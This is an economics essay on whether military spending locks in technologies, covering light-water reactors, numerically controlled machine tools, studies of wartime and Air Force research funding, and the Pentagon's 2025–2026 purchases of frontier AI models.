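Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, but it makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is expensive to separate. The United States had built enrichment plants to make bombs, so it could supply enriched fuel more easily than other Western countries.

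The rivals had military backing too. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg points out that gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors were well suited to making plutonium for weapons, because operators could change the fuel without shutting down. That helped these designs lead in the early years of nuclear power. The contest was partly between two military uses of reactors, making plutonium for bombs and propelling ships.

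### From submarine to power station

Captain Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program, and scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested cooling a submarine reactor with water kept under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. According to *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020), they had two reasons: neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could fit inside a hull, and naval engineers already knew how to work with water.

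Rickover also paid for a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. According to Touran, he preferred it at first because it was efficient and its pumps were silent. The pressurized-water submarine *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* suffered leaks, and the Navy later replaced its reactor with a pressurized-water one. For submarines, at least, the Navy chose light water after trying a rival.

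Rickover's team was also designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier when President Eisenhower cut the project's funding. The team turned it into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, wanted to do more research first but was overruled. Cowan adds that Rickover saw the plant as a way to keep learning for a future carrier.

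Shippingport cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, so utilities had no economic reason to buy another. But the Navy's program gave its contractors experience. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. The two main contractors, Westinghouse and GE, had also finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. One early plant, Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, cost 23 percent less than projected, and a group of New England utilities paid the full cost.

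In 1963 GE offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price and cover any overrun itself. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Liebowitz and Margolis expect low initial prices to help a better technology overcome an established rival. Here, low prices helped the companies that already had a head start from the Navy.

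American subsidies helped the light-water reactor spread to Europe. France had hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear organization founded in 1957, would promote the French gas-graphite reactor. But the subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, which favored GE, Westinghouse and their European subsidiaries. According to Cowan, Americans then took Europe's willingness to abandon its own design as a sign that light water was good, and Europeans drew the same conclusion from the rush of American orders. France gave up gas-graphite in 1969.

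### How the head start grew

Cowan focuses mainly on increasing returns that build up over time, and the first kind is learning by doing. He cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. He also cites work by Paul Joskow and George Rozanski on how plants became more reliable as operators gained experience.

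The second kind is learning which technology is better, which Cowan modeled in 1991. Cowan compares buyers to a gambler who does fairly well on the first of several slot machines and so never finds out whether the others pay more. Larger plants and longer production runs also cut costs, but Cowan gives these less weight because they do not depend on past adoptions.

Judging by Zimmerman's numbers, the learning from construction seems to have tailed off quickly. If so, a rival needed to build only a few plants to catch up on cost, though each would have been very expensive. Expectations may have mattered more than experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the reactors ordered that year were designed to produce 926 on average. Utilities were buying on the manufacturers' promises, and many of the promised savings never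 came.

### Was light water worse?

Cowan's best evidence against light water is about reliability. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had produced a larger share of their maximum output than light-water reactors. These averages don't adjust for differences in regulation. Light water does much better when each country has equal weight, because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water still comes out ahead. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors had also done well since the mid-1980s.

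Reliability is only one part of cost, and heavy-water plants gain some of their advantage from refueling while they run. Early cost estimates gave buyers little reason to avoid light water. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarized studies that put electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor and 0.68 cents from a pressurized-water reactor, both light-water types. The estimates were 0.65 cents for a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and 1.03 cents for a sodium-graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the widest gap might be within the margin of error.

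The safety record is also mixed. A light-water reactor needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because its used fuel still gives off heat. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) attributes the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima to loss of coolant. But two American sodium-cooled reactors partially melted down, in 1955 and 1966, and the Chernobyl reactor used a graphite moderator. Rofer also argues that the government cut safety research that might have led to fixes for light water, so some of the design's faults may come from neglect. Light water was not clearly the best choice, but the evidence that it was the wrong one is much weaker.

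Rofer has a different explanation for why American rivals disappeared. Around 1968 Milton Shaw, a Rickover protégé who ran the Commission's reactor research, dropped every design except the sodium-cooled breeder, because experts expected uranium to run short. The prototype breeder was never finished. Utilities were already ordering large light-water plants when Shaw made this decision, so it probably strengthened the light-water design's lead without creating it.

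Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors and a larger share of capacity. Newer designs have not started to displace them, although China has run a small gas-cooled plant commercially since 2023 and the American company TerraPower began work on a sodium-cooled one in Wyoming in 2024. Many of the small reactors now on sale also use light water. In 2025 Ontario, whose existing power reactors all use heavy water, approved construction of a light-water model.

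The light-water reactor comes closer to passing the four-part test than any technology discussed so far. Gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors were workable rivals. Naval work probably tipped the American choice toward light water, although cheap enriched fuel and early cost estimates also favored it. Utilities kept buying the design for decades, even though they didn't need a reactor compact enough for a submarine.

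Switching costs explain only part of light water's survival. Lindberg argues that licensing rules developed around light water, especially in countries that follow the American approach, and put other designs at a disadvantage. But France and Britain switched to light water after investing heavily in gas-cooled reactors, and Ontario made a similar choice. These buyers accepted the costs of switching, perhaps because so many others had already improved the dominant design. Their choices fit both Arthur's account of increasing returns and the simpler explanation that light water had become the better product.

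### Two ways to automate a machinist

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. After the Second World War, engineers wanted to automate them without losing their ability to make many different parts. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two methods. In record-playback, which GE and the toolmaker Gisholt developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced copies. In numerical control, programmers turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

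John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea of numerical control to the Air Force in 1949 and hired MIT to do most of the research. MIT demonstrated a working machine in 1952, but aircraft companies would not risk their own money on the technology.

*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes how Air Force officials created a market for numerically controlled machine tools in 1955. The service was stockpiling machine tools to avoid another shortage like the one during the Korean War mobilization. Officials changed the specifications to numerical control and put the machines in contractors' factories instead of storage. The Air Force bought 63 new machines and converted 42 old ones, which brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. It also paid contractors to learn how to use the machines.

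The Air Force needed a common programming language so that it could move work quickly from one factory to another, but aircraft companies had more than forty languages. MIT's Douglas Ross designed a general one called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which could control motion along five axes at once. The industry's trade association adopted it, and government contracts began to require it. Early versions were unreliable, and APT needed a large computer and skilled programmers.

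Smaller firms had trouble getting information about APT because membership of the group that developed it was expensive. A rival system from the Alwac company ran on smaller computers and impressed a committee of the trade association, but Alwac did not get comparable public money. Noble argues that APT held back simpler languages for a decade.

### Did managers choose control over cost?

Noble thinks record-playback lost partly because it left machinists in charge. An engineer who had worked on both methods at GE told him that numerical control put management in control of the process. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback reportedly asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". Cost mattered less than usual because the Air Force was paying. A third option, Specialmatic, also let machinists do the programming, but it never caught on, according to Rough Type's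 *The politics of programming*.

Noble himself raises the strong objection that record-playback could not make the complex four- and five-axis parts the Air Force wanted, and that numerical control promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guided conventional tools. Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, adds that record-playback copied a machinist's mistakes along with the skill. This was a serious drawback for turbine blades and other parts designed from mathematical theory.

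Hamilton's history of the British industry describes four companies that developed automatic controls for machine tools in the mid-1950s, which shows that engineers outside the American program were interested in the same general approach. The companies found few customers, and all the early projects failed. Hamilton mainly blames conservative British toolmakers for the lack of sales, but the episode also suggests how much American manufacturers gained from a guaranteed buyer.

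Historians disagreed about Noble's book. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture, the labor historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic, while Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought it neglected economic explanations. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, objected that small workshops had embraced numerical control and that experienced machinists still ran the machines. Kuttner claimed that about 90 percent of the machines were in such shops. James Fallows replied by citing a 1983 survey in which 60 percent were in plants with more than a hundred employees.

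Those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no longer concentrated in large plants. It had spread slowly, though, and in the late 1970s only about 2 percent of American machine tools used it.

Machinists kept more control over numerically controlled machines than managers had hoped. Noble found that machinists often slowed the machines by hand, and that someone had to correct for worn cutters and programming errors. Operators at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, routinely edited the programs, while a GE plant in Massachusetts with similar machines did not allow it. A strong union and Norwegian labor law explain the difference, so numerical control did not by itself take power away from the shop floor.

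### Cheaper machines from Japan

Noble writes that American toolmakers competed to meet the Air Force's performance requirements and had no incentive to make cheaper machines for ordinary customers. Japanese companies, which got much of their early knowledge of numerical control from the United States, did well with those customers. They used small built-in computers to make simpler, cheaper machines that suited small workshops. Japan was the world's fourth-largest producer of machine tools in 1975 and the largest by 1982.

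The basic method of numerical control survived this change, probably because it was useful. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that American industries more exposed to the computerized version between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and cut production jobs. The paper does not compare numerical control with an improved record-playback system, which nobody developed.

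Numerical control therefore meets fewer of the test's four conditions than light water does. Record-playback was a workable rival for simpler parts but not for the most complex aircraft work. Air Force money clearly tipped the American industry toward numerical control in the 1950s, though cheap computers would probably have made it attractive later anyway. The method outlasted the Air Force's program, but there is little evidence that switching costs kept it in place. APT is a better candidate, since contractors gave up languages that worked to keep their government business. But this shows the government's influence while it was still buying, and cheaper machines later let other customers avoid APT.

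In both cases the armed forces paid for something most civilians did not need, a reactor small enough for a submarine or a machine that could cut along five axes. Public money then helped bring the design into civilian power stations and private factories, while its American rivals had no sponsor of similar size. The later histories differ largely because alternatives were easier to try in machine tools than in reactors. A small workshop could buy one Japanese lathe and see whether it was profitable, while a utility that wanted a different kind of reactor had to commit to it for decades and win approval from a regulator used to light-water reactors.

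## How large and lasting are the effects across many technologies?

Historians study reactors and machine tools partly because military money seems to have mattered so much to their development, so these cases are a poor guide to how often military money matters. Vernon Ruttan tried to generalize in his 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, which covers mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology. In a lecture that year, he argued that American and world technology would be "vastly different" without military research and procurement.

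His account of the computer is typical. The Army paid for ENIAC, an all-purpose electronic computer completed in 1946. The Korean War led IBM to enter the computer business, and IBM's first model, the 701, began as the Defense Calculator. Work on SAGE, an Air Force system for tracking enemy aircraft, then helped persuade IBM to build a commercial computer entirely from transistors.

Ruttan did not expect the armed forces to keep playing this role. He thought the end of the Cold War had turned the Pentagon toward short-term needs, and mergers had cut the number of its largest contractors from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. He also doubted that private companies would replace military money, because few can wait ten or twenty years for a return.

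In a 2006 review, *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, Higgs objected that Ruttan seemed to have picked industries in which he already knew the government had been important. Higgs also wanted to know the net benefit, since the engineers and money that went into military projects could have produced something else. Ruttan admitted that this opportunity cost was "very heavy" but didn't estimate it. Higgs considered the military connection almost incidental, because the US government had found it easiest to spend large sums on technology in the name of defense.

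Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, asked why Ruttan had left out shipping containers, pharmaceuticals and electron microscopes, which the military adopted from civilian use. He also complained that Ruttan never seriously considered what would have happened without the military. For example, the government could have given the money for computer networks to the National Science Foundation from the start.

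Brauer's boldest counterfactual concerns the airship. He suggests that the airplane may be a second-best technology that survived because of the First World War. German Zeppelins had carried some 40,000 airline passengers by 1914. During the war they were about as fast as airplanes and could carry far more, but searchlights and gunfire made them too vulnerable. However, airplanes soon became much faster than airships, and passengers would have valued speed in peacetime too, which weakens the case for military lock-in. Brauer more convincingly criticizes Ruttan for introducing path dependence in his opening chapter and then never applying it to his cases.

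Biotechnology, one of Ruttan's own examples, also supports his critics, because public money can evidently launch a general-purpose technology without a military buyer. Ruttan expected biotechnology to produce the most important general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century, yet foundations and government agencies such as the National Institutes of Health provided almost all of its early research money.

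Ruttan doubted that statistics could ever settle the question and trusted careful histories more. Economists have since found ways to test parts of his thesis. Most of their studies test whether military money increased innovation or productivity, and one also tests whether it changed the direction of invention. Only one study comes close to measuring lock-in.

### Research contracts in the Second World War

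The best evidence on the direction of innovation comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of the American research effort during World War II. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in recent prices, for work on radar, rockets, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

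In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all these contracts and matched them to US patents. For each cluster, defined as one field of technology in one county, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research. They compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares, allowing for permanent differences between clusters and for nationwide changes from year to year.

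Gross and Sampat found that patenting followed similar trends before the war in the clusters that later got more OSRD research and in the other clusters. This suggests that OSRD, which did not choose its contractors at random, was not just picking places that were about to grow anyway. The clusters with more OSRD research saw patenting jump during the war and drop back when the contracts ended, but then they pulled steadily ahead of the others. By 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none.

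Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home to MIT's wartime radar laboratory, is an extreme example. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell almost to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen again, to more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat's findings suggest that the later growth came from agglomeration, the tendency of companies and skilled workers to gather where others in the same field already are. New companies started up in these clusters, existing ones moved in, and inventors increasingly cited their neighbors' patents. Gross and Sampat also ruled out several simpler explanations. Most of the growth came from patents that did not cite OSRD inventions and from organizations that had not held OSRD contracts, and the effect was about as large where the government paid for little research after the war as where it paid for a lot.

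Some evidence suggests that OSRD research also led to more local jobs. In 1980, counties with wartime OSRD research related to a particular electrical industry had about 90 percent more employment in that industry than counties without it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on patents because Gross and Sampat had no comparable employment figures from before the war.

These numbers measure gaps between places, which can widen without any national gain. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with only a small amount of OSRD research, which suggests that some inventive work moved elsewhere. The benefits also went entirely to counties already among the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s. Senator Harley Kilgore warned during the war that OSRD was concentrating its money in big companies and a few universities. MIT, Harvard and Caltech received nearly half of the money.

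To find out whether the United States as a whole changed direction, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. They measured how much patenting grew after the war in fields with a lot of OSRD research, relative to fields with none, and whether that difference was larger in the United States than abroad. In the quarter of fields with the most OSRD research, American patenting ended up more than 40 percent higher than the foreign comparison would predict. Electronics and communications gained the most.

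The comparison between countries is good evidence that American invention changed direction, but weaker evidence that the wartime contracts alone caused the change. The US military kept funding electronics, missiles and radar during the Cold War, and the comparison between countries separates the effects of that spending from those of OSRD's less well than the comparison between counties does.

A lasting change of direction does not require lock-in, since a region can specialize in electronics without being stuck with a particular circuit or supplier. The growth of these clusters does resemble the process in Arthur's model, because agglomeration is a form of increasing returns. But patenting became less concentrated in the clusters that OSRD had funded, mostly because the largest patent holder in each lost share to others. The study did not compare rival technologies or measure switching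 costs, so it cannot show that buyers were unable to switch technologies.

### Does military research displace private research?

If the armed forces hire scientists who would otherwise have worked on civilian products, the gain to the economy could be small or even negative. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* with data on industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries and on French companies. Governments may support industries already about to grow, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The study therefore used predicted changes in defense research spending, which should depend more on military priorities than on an industry's prospects.

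Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10 percent, its privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent. Productivity also increased. Private research rose in the same industry in other countries too, so the country that pays does not keep all the benefits.

This answers part of Higgs's objection, since military research seems to attract private money within an industry instead of driving it away. It does not show whether other industries lost researchers as a result. The study also measures only the amount of research, so it cannot show whether companies that spend more on research are tied to what the military asked for.

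Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, studied the whole US economy over 125 years. They used news about unexpected changes in military spending to estimate the effects on output and productivity over the following fifteen years. Each extra dollar of government spending raised GDP by about a dollar in the short run and by significantly more in the long run. According to the Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?*, the long-run gain can reach $1.20 to $2 per dollar when the money goes to research.

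The gains took years to appear. Productivity, innovation and private investment all fell at first, then recovered and kept rising. Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the later growth to public spending on research, the only kind that was still clearly higher ten years after a military buildup began. Public spending on buildings and equipment had shorter-lived effects, and everyday government consumption had little effect at any stage.

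Increases in public research had even larger and longer-lasting effects than military spending in general, and most of these increases were only weakly related to war. Higgs therefore seems to have been right that what the government buys matters more than whether the spending is military. Military spending on ammunition and fuel is unlikely to have the same effects as military spending on research.

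These long-run estimates rest on limited evidence, because 125 years contain only about eight separate fifteen-year periods. The main findings held up when Antolin-Diaz and Surico excluded the Second World War. But the estimates are averages for the whole economy, so they measure the amount of growth and innovation, not which technologies won.

### Did the war make American factories more productive?

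Wartime aircraft plants are the classic example of learning by doing. As a plant built more planes, each one took fewer hours of work. But the armed forces gave more orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, so rising productivity may have led to the orders instead of resulting from them.

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) used shifts in military strategy to isolate changes in demand. Strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters, regardless of conditions at any one plant. Ilzetzki therefore measured demand at each plant by the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants. If bomber production rose everywhere else, a particular bomber plant was probably getting more orders for strategic reasons too.

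The records cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Ilzetzki found that each 1 percent increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were operating close to capacity. Those plants had the most to gain from replacing near-handmade methods with production lines, sending work to subcontractors and reducing absenteeism. The busiest plants with the largest wartime output also patented more in the decade after the war.

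The economist Alexander Field, who also studied the rubber program, argues that mobilization made American manufacturing less productive overall. Total factor productivity, the amount of output produced from a given amount of labor and capital, had grown by about 3 percent a year in manufacturing from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that it fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, and by 1.4 percent a year over the longer period from 1941 to 1948.

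Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Ilzetzki measured improvement at plants making particular models, while Field measured it across the whole sector, including the cost of changing from one product to another. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) gives the example of a factory that gets steadily better at building B-24s, then stops and replaces its machine tools to make B-29s. The B-29s are much more expensive at first and become cheaper as workers learn. The factory is improving on almost any day, but it may be no more productive at the end than it was at the start.

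Field's wartime figures are less certain than his figure for 1941 to 1948. About 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference came from better quality and how much from inflation. So Field puts more weight on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods.

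The longer comparison, from 1941 to 1948, depends heavily on how Field counts wartime factories. He calculates productivity growth by subtracting 0.7 times the growth of labor and 0.3 times the growth of capital from the growth of output. Output per hour hardly changed over those years, while capital grew by 6.75 percent a year. Almost all of the measured decline in productivity therefore comes from new buildings and machines that did not help workers produce more per hour.

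Much of that capital belonged to the government. According to Field, government-owned plants and equipment equaled about 8 percent of private manufacturers' capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948. Leaving them out would reduce the decline from 1.4 to about 0.5 percent a year. That is still very poor compared with the 1930s, so Field's conclusion does not depend on the exact value of the government's plants.

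It is harder to estimate how much the war reduced productivity. Field assumes that the rapid productivity growth of the 1930s would have continued in peacetime. If so, manufacturing productivity in 1948 was about 27 percent lower than it would have been without the war. But few industries keep up such rapid growth for two decades, so the real loss was probably smaller.

Field (2008) also doubts that military research did much for the wider economy. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* reports that productivity outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. But this period is too early to count against Gross and Sampat, who found that the clusters OSRD funded took off in the 1950s. The slow start also fits the pattern in Antolin-Diaz and Surico, where productivity falls before it rises. Field's evidence is stronger against the idea that wartime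 production helped the postwar economy than against the same idea about wartime research.

Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, mostly agrees with Field but thinks wartime success may have made engineers more confident and their employers more willing to pay for research. Neither productivity figures nor blueprints would reveal this benefit. Rockoff's example is his own father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board and who filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything specific his father had learned in the war. Rockoff and Field agree that the effect is hard to test.

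Field's work on productivity also bears on lock-in. American factories stopped making most war goods around the time the fighting ended, and much of their specialized equipment became obsolete early. A surge in buying can therefore create enormous industrial capacity without locking in any of the designs it was built to produce.

### Do companies that win once keep winning?

The study that comes closest to measuring lock-in is about a peacetime program. The US Air Force gives small research contracts to small companies through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a program that Congress created in 1982. Traditionally, the Air Force specified in detail what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

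*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump in results at the line between winning and losing. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-scoring proposals won. A company just above the cutoff should be very similar to one just below it, except that it received the contract. If the winners do much better afterwards, the contract is the likely reason. This comparison would be unreliable if evaluators could adjust scores to make their favorites win, but Howell and colleagues found no unusual bunching of companies just above the cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff also had similar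 histories of patents, investment and military contracts.

The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR contract. The effects below are in percentage points, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent is 10 points.

| What happened afterwards | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a specified competition |
|---|---|---|
| Company won a Defense Department contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
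| Company raised venture capital | About +12 points | No clear effect |
| Company obtained a patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Company obtained an unusually original patent | +7 points | No clear effect |
| Company won further SBIR contracts | No clear effect | Increase, with weak statistical support |

The open contracts achieved more even though they were worth about $50,000 each and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for the specified ones. Howell and colleagues think they worked because companies could propose uses the military had not thought of, and could then show investors that a very large customer was interested.

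Open competitions also attracted younger companies, many of them in places like Silicon Valley, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Among the 507 companies that had applied to a specified competition before an open one, winning the open one still led to more military contracts and more original patents. Specified competitions produced better patent results when their topics were broader. One of the study's authors worked for the Air Force, but the design leaves fairly little room for bias, because the scores and the cutoff were fixed before anyone knew the results.

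The table's evidence on lock-in is in its last row. Officials had long complained about "SBIR mills", companies that live on one small research contract after another without selling much to anyone. The comparison at the cutoff suggests that winning a specified competition makes a company more likely to win another, beyond what its quality would explain. The estimate is only weakly significant in the main sample, but a similar effect in specified competitions from 2003 to 2016, before the open ones existed, makes it more believable.

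Open competitions may also develop this problem over time. They were only a few years old when the study ended, so companies had had little time to come to depend on them. Nearly all the applicants to open competitions in 2020 were new to the Air Force program, compared with about 60 percent of applicants to specified competitions in 2019.

Even the effect in specified competitions meets only part of the four-part test. Rival companies existed, and an early military contract improved the winner's chances of getting another. But the Air Force was still the customer, so we cannot tell whether the advantage would have lasted once it stopped buying. The study also did not measure switching costs. Repeat winners may have learned to write better proposals, in which case the Air Force could have replaced them at little cost.

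## How much frontier AI do armed forces buy?

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. These companies are so large that the agreements make up a tiny part of their income. The Air Force contracts that helped young companies attract investors were far smaller, at about $50,000 each.

### What the July 2025 agreements cover

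The four deals are other transaction agreements, a type of US contract that falls outside the standard federal purchasing rules. The two sides mostly negotiate the terms case by case. The $200 million is a ceiling, so the department may pay much less. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps instead of answering one question. The Pentagon did not say which missions the agents were for.

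More detail came out in September 2026, after a lawsuit forced the government to release over 400 pages of contract papers, many with long passages blacked out. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on their models' performance, forecast the risks of future models, and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion. In return, they could receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI.

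The department was therefore buying advice as well as software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. They have the same conflict when they advise on strategy, since they gain if the military adopts more AI. They also learn what the military is likely to want next, which may be worth more to them than the fee.

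Later amendments added more work, but the government blacked out the descriptions. An amendment with OpenAI, dated 27 February 2026, provides for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run US operations around the world.

### Chatbots for three million people

The department's most widely used AI product is GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Staff can use all three with sensitive but not classified information. The department had planned to add Anthropic's Claude before the two sides fell out over limits on its use.

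Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 1.5 million people were using the department's AI platform by June 2026, whereas 80,000 had been using AI tools the previous December. Fortune (2026) noted that this was less than half the workforce, and that nobody had shown whether the work was good.

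The average user used the platform lightly at first. In the first five months, 1.3 million people entered "tens of millions" of prompts, according to a Pentagon press release. Even 99 million prompts would come to about 76 per person, or fewer than four a week. The prompt count may understate how much work the platform did, because staff had also set up hundreds of thousands of agents.

### The classified networks

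On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Oracle brought the number to eight, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing.

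Claude had reached the classified networks earlier through Palantir, an integrator, which is a contractor that builds other firms' products into the system the military uses. Anthropic was then the only one of the four companies with July 2025 agreements to have a model in classified use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

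The department did not say how much it would pay the eight companies. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official said that some had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow.

### How much of the companies' revenue is military?

Anthropic's agreement runs for two years, so the company could earn at most an average of $25 million a quarter from it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. The agreement would account for about 0.15 percent of that, or 0.3 percent if the department paid the full amount in a single year. The share is smaller still for Google, whose parent company takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. In 1962, by comparison, the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit sold.

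The $200 million ceiling leaves out sales through other companies. Palantir included Claude in its military software, and S&P Global reports that Microsoft built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon. A March 2026 court filing gives a better idea of the total. In it, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's 2026 revenue depended on work for the Defense Department, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*.

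That is several times what the July 2025 agreement could bring in over a year, but even $900 million would be only about 3 percent of the roughly $28 billion that Anthropic earned in the second and third quarters alone. Rao made this projection for a lawsuit in which the company wanted to show that it would suffer serious harm, so the true figure may be lower.

Counts of all government AI contracts give larger numbers. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99 percent of the potential value.

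The committed money comes to about $2.9 billion a year. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, so the US government's share is about 0.1 percent. Even if the government paid the full $91.8 billion in one year, its share would be less than 4 percent. The search would miss contracts that do not mention AI in their descriptions, and it probably includes some where AI is a minor part.

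*The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the Defense Department set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with nine AI companies in the last fiscal year. That is around 0.6 percent of the defense budget, and not all of it was for frontier models. Palantir, for example, sells the Maven system, which analyzes battlefield data and helps identify targets. Maven is now a "program of record", so it will receive regular long-term funding, which is more secure than the funding a model maker gets under a prototype agreement. All these totals are rough, and the Brennan Center warns that few safeguards ensure that spending on military AI is properly accounted for.

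### Is there a procurement surge?

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would be a surge in spending if Congress approved it. The totals below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the AI figures come from Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026). The figures for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them, come from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

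| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Part outside the regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | $1.01 trillion | $1.45 trillion | $350 billion |
| AI programs | No comparable figure | $58.5 billion | At least $46 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion |

The last column shows money that depends on a separate reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes $102.5 billion of this one-time money for "next generation technology and autonomy". That is close to the table's AI and drone figures combined.

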